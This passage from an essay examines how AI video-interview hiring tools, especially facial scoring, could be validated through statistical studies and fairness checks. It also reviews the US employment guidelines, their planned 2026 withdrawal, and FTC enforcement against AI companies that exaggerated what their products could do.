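where R² is the share of variance in performance that the full model explains, ΔR² is the part the face adds, and 7.85 is 2.80 squared. In the earlier example of overlapping scores, words explained 16 percent and the face added 0.21 percentage points. Detecting that takes about 3,100 hires, more than most employers make in years. HireVue's later study of 6,345 tutors would have been large enough, if the model included facial data.

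However, the vendor doesn't need to detect a gain that small. It can decide in advance how large a gain would justify filming and scoring people's faces. If it chooses one percentage point, the study needs about 650 hires, and the facial data fails the test if the study rules out a gain that large. Only the vendor could have retrained the model, but any large customer could have made the comparison a condition of buying it.

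Each check then needs to be repeated for each group. A score fails if it is clearly less stable or less accurate for one group, or if it selects far fewer people from that group without evidence that the difference reflects their work. New York's bias audits cover only selection rates. In the earlier example, smiling correlated 0.25 with performance for most employees and not at all for the remaining fifth. Detecting that difference reliably would take data on about 765 hires, including about 150 from the smaller group.

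Some groups, such as people with partial facial paralysis, will never be large enough for a statistical comparison, because no employer hires hundreds of them. But a vendor could ask a dozen people with the condition to read prepared answers, then compare their scores with those of other people reading the same words. A disability organisation with access to the product could have done this too. A large, consistent gap would be reason enough to stop scoring faces.

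### The guidelines that employers already had

Most of this was standard advice long before 2014. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, and three other agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The guidelines accept evidence that a test predicts performance, that its content represents the job, or that it measures a characteristic important to the job. A prediction study normally has to find a relationship between scores and performance that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and test scores must not influence the performance ratings they are compared with. The guidelines also warn against testing many predictors and keeping the few that work, a particular danger for software with 15,000 attributes.

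Under the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, an employer cannot use a test's reputation, name, promotional literature, testimonials or usage figures in place of evidence that the test is valid. That rules out nearly everything vendors published between 2014 and 2019, including Unilever's praise and HireVue's total of 12 million interviews. An employer may rely on a vendor's studies only if the people studied did substantially the same work, and the employer remains responsible if the evidence turns out to be inadequate.

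The weakness of the guidelines is that they encourage valid tests but do not require a validity study where there is no adverse impact. If the hiring process as a whole has no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually ask about its separate parts.

Even this limited requirement may soon disappear. In June, the Justice Department told the EEOC in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. It argued that they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, and that courts should presume selection tests are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the opinion does not have the force of law and that applicants can still sue over adverse impact.

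Agencies have begun to act on it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal hiring, removed the guidelines from its regulations on 31 July 2026, though it still requires hiring practices to be job-related. The EEOC planned to rescind its own version in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October it had sent the plan to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule was known by early December, so the guidelines were apparently still in force. In June the government extended until 2029 the related duty to keep records of applicants' race and sex, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026), but the EEOC has proposed ending that duty as well.

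Former agency leaders objected to the presumption that tests are job-related, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under civil rights law is whether a screening device, of any kind, measures what the job requires. The Justice Department's examples of tests to be presumed job-related were background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores. Psychologists have studied aptitude tests for a century, so presuming that they are relevant is at least an informed guess. Software that scores smiles has no comparable record, and presuming that it is job-related would remove one of the few ways to make an employer produce evidence.

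The *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, published by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, call for evidence that a test is valid whether or not it disadvantages a group. The evidence has to support the particular use an employer makes of the scores, since a score might be valid for ranking sales applicants but not for rejecting drivers. The fifth edition came out in 2018, and an earlier edition was available when HireVue launched its scores. In 2023 the society also recommended that scores from AI-based assessments predict performance, be fair and stay consistent when people retake the assessment, and that developers document their work well enough for others to verify it. As a professional body, the society cannot make vendors follow any of this.

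### What advertising law requires

Consumer protection law covers vendors' claims even when nobody suffers discrimination. Since the 1970s, the FTC has required companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. How much evidence they need depends on the claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing it and what experts in the field would accept. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim.

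HireVue therefore needed a comparison of its scores with human ratings before it claimed to predict performance more accurately than human evaluators. HireVue may have had such a comparison, and the FTC could have asked to see it in 2019 without any new law about AI.

The agency has since used the rule against several AI companies. In September 2024 it announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a lawyer's. In December 2024 it brought a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias.

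The FTC's case against Workado is the closest parallel to interview software. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC alleged that the company had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing and then sold it for general use, where it performed poorly. Under the final order of August 2025, Workado may not make claims about accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence", and must keep that evidence. A hiring vendor takes a similar risk when it trains a model on one firm's sales staff and advertises it for every job.

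The change of administration in 2025 did not end these cases. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in December 2025, but settled with two more companies, Growth Cave and Air AI, in early 2026, according to a timeline by Everything-PR. Fleischaker, a lawyer, thinks scrutiny of misleading AI claims has intensified (*"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, 2026). In July 2026 the agency also proposed a policy on developers who alter their models' outputs in response to state laws, which is a separate issue from exaggerated capabilities, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

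None of these cases concerned a hiring test, and lawyers still don't know exactly what evidence would satisfy the FTC. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the evidence will probably include information about how the company trained and tested its model. The rule also gives vendors a reason to be vague, because nobody can check a promise to "reveal potential". It doesn't require vendors to publish their evidence, even when that evidence is good.

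### The assumption that the product works

Raji and colleagues think the gap in policy extends well beyond hiring. They argue that lawmakers, critics and ethicists mostly assume AI products work, and go straight to asking whether they are fair, explainable or open to misuse. One of their examples is audits of hiring tools, which compare groups' selection rates and rarely mention validation. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

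The order of the questions affects which remedies make sense. Telling rejected candidates how software scored them helps them improve only if the score has something to do with the job. Otherwise, they learn only how to raise the score, for example by smiling more. Meaningful consent also depends on whether the software works, since a candidate who agrees to facial analysis probably assumes that it does what the vendor says.

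Raji and colleagues started with a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and selected 283 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the causes into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, failures after release, and false or exaggerated claims. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which gives official advice to governments, has a section on products that don't function as expected and reproduces a taxonomy of such failures that appears to be theirs.

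"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" uses cases chosen because something had gone wrong, so they show how products fail but not what share of products fail. AI has also improved enormously since 2022. The paper lists inferring personal characteristics from appearance as a conceptually impossible task, which goes too far for the claims here, because faces do carry some information about emotion and a small correlation between smiling and sales is quite possible. The paper acknowledges that arguments of this kind are sometimes contested and may need further evidence of failure. Its case for asking first whether a product works still holds if the product turns out to work.

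### Cost, secrecy and the comparison with people

The best objection to requiring proof is the cost. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items that the Uniform Guidelines treat as essential in documenting a prediction study, and argues that such demands discourage employers from trying anything new. Many employers hire too few people to run a study, however much they spend. In the Australian records of recorded interviews, the median interview had 10 candidates, and a firm interviewing on that scale would need decades to reach 190 hires.

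Even a small employer can check a system by submitting one recording twice or changing the background. The vendor is better placed to run the expensive studies because it can spread the cost over hundreds of customers. The EEOC guidelines encourage employers to pool their data, and let them use a test while a study is under way if they already have substantial evidence that it works. A vendor with such evidence for a new method therefore wouldn't have to wait a year before selling it, though a vendor with no evidence would.

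Secrecy is a weaker objection to these checks. Vendors have a legitimate interest in protecting their models, but an outsider can run most of the checks without seeing any code, and a vendor can publish the effect of removing the facial data without revealing how the model works. Secrecy can also hide serious mistakes. Raji and colleagues describe how Idaho used a formula it called a trade secret to cut disabled people's Medicaid assistance. When a court ordered the state to disclose the formula, it turned out to rest on data so faulty that its developers had discarded two thirds of the records.

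The objection that human interviewers rarely face any of these tests is harder to answer. Under the guidelines, an employer whose informal interviews produce adverse impact should remove that impact, turn the interview into a scored procedure and validate it, or justify the interview in some other way. But few employers keep the records needed to find out whether their managers can pick good staff. If regulators demanded proof only from software, some employers would go back to unstructured interviews, which predict performance poorly.

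There are reasons to hold software to a higher standard than human interviewers. One manager's odd preferences affect only that manager's vacancies, and a rejected candidate can apply elsewhere, but a flawed model may reject the same person at every company that uses it. Vendors also advertised their products as better than human interviewers, and supporting that claim requires evidence about both.

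The fairest way to compare the software with an employer's usual interviewers is to have both rate the same applicants, hire without regard to the software's scores, and see whose ratings better match later performance. Suppose the software's scores correlate 0.25 with performance, the interviewers' ratings correlate 0.20 with performance, and the two sets of ratings correlate 0.50 with each other. An employer would need about 2,900 hires to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the software was better. A vendor with data on 200 hires could reasonably say that its scores predict performance, but not that they do so better than interviewers.
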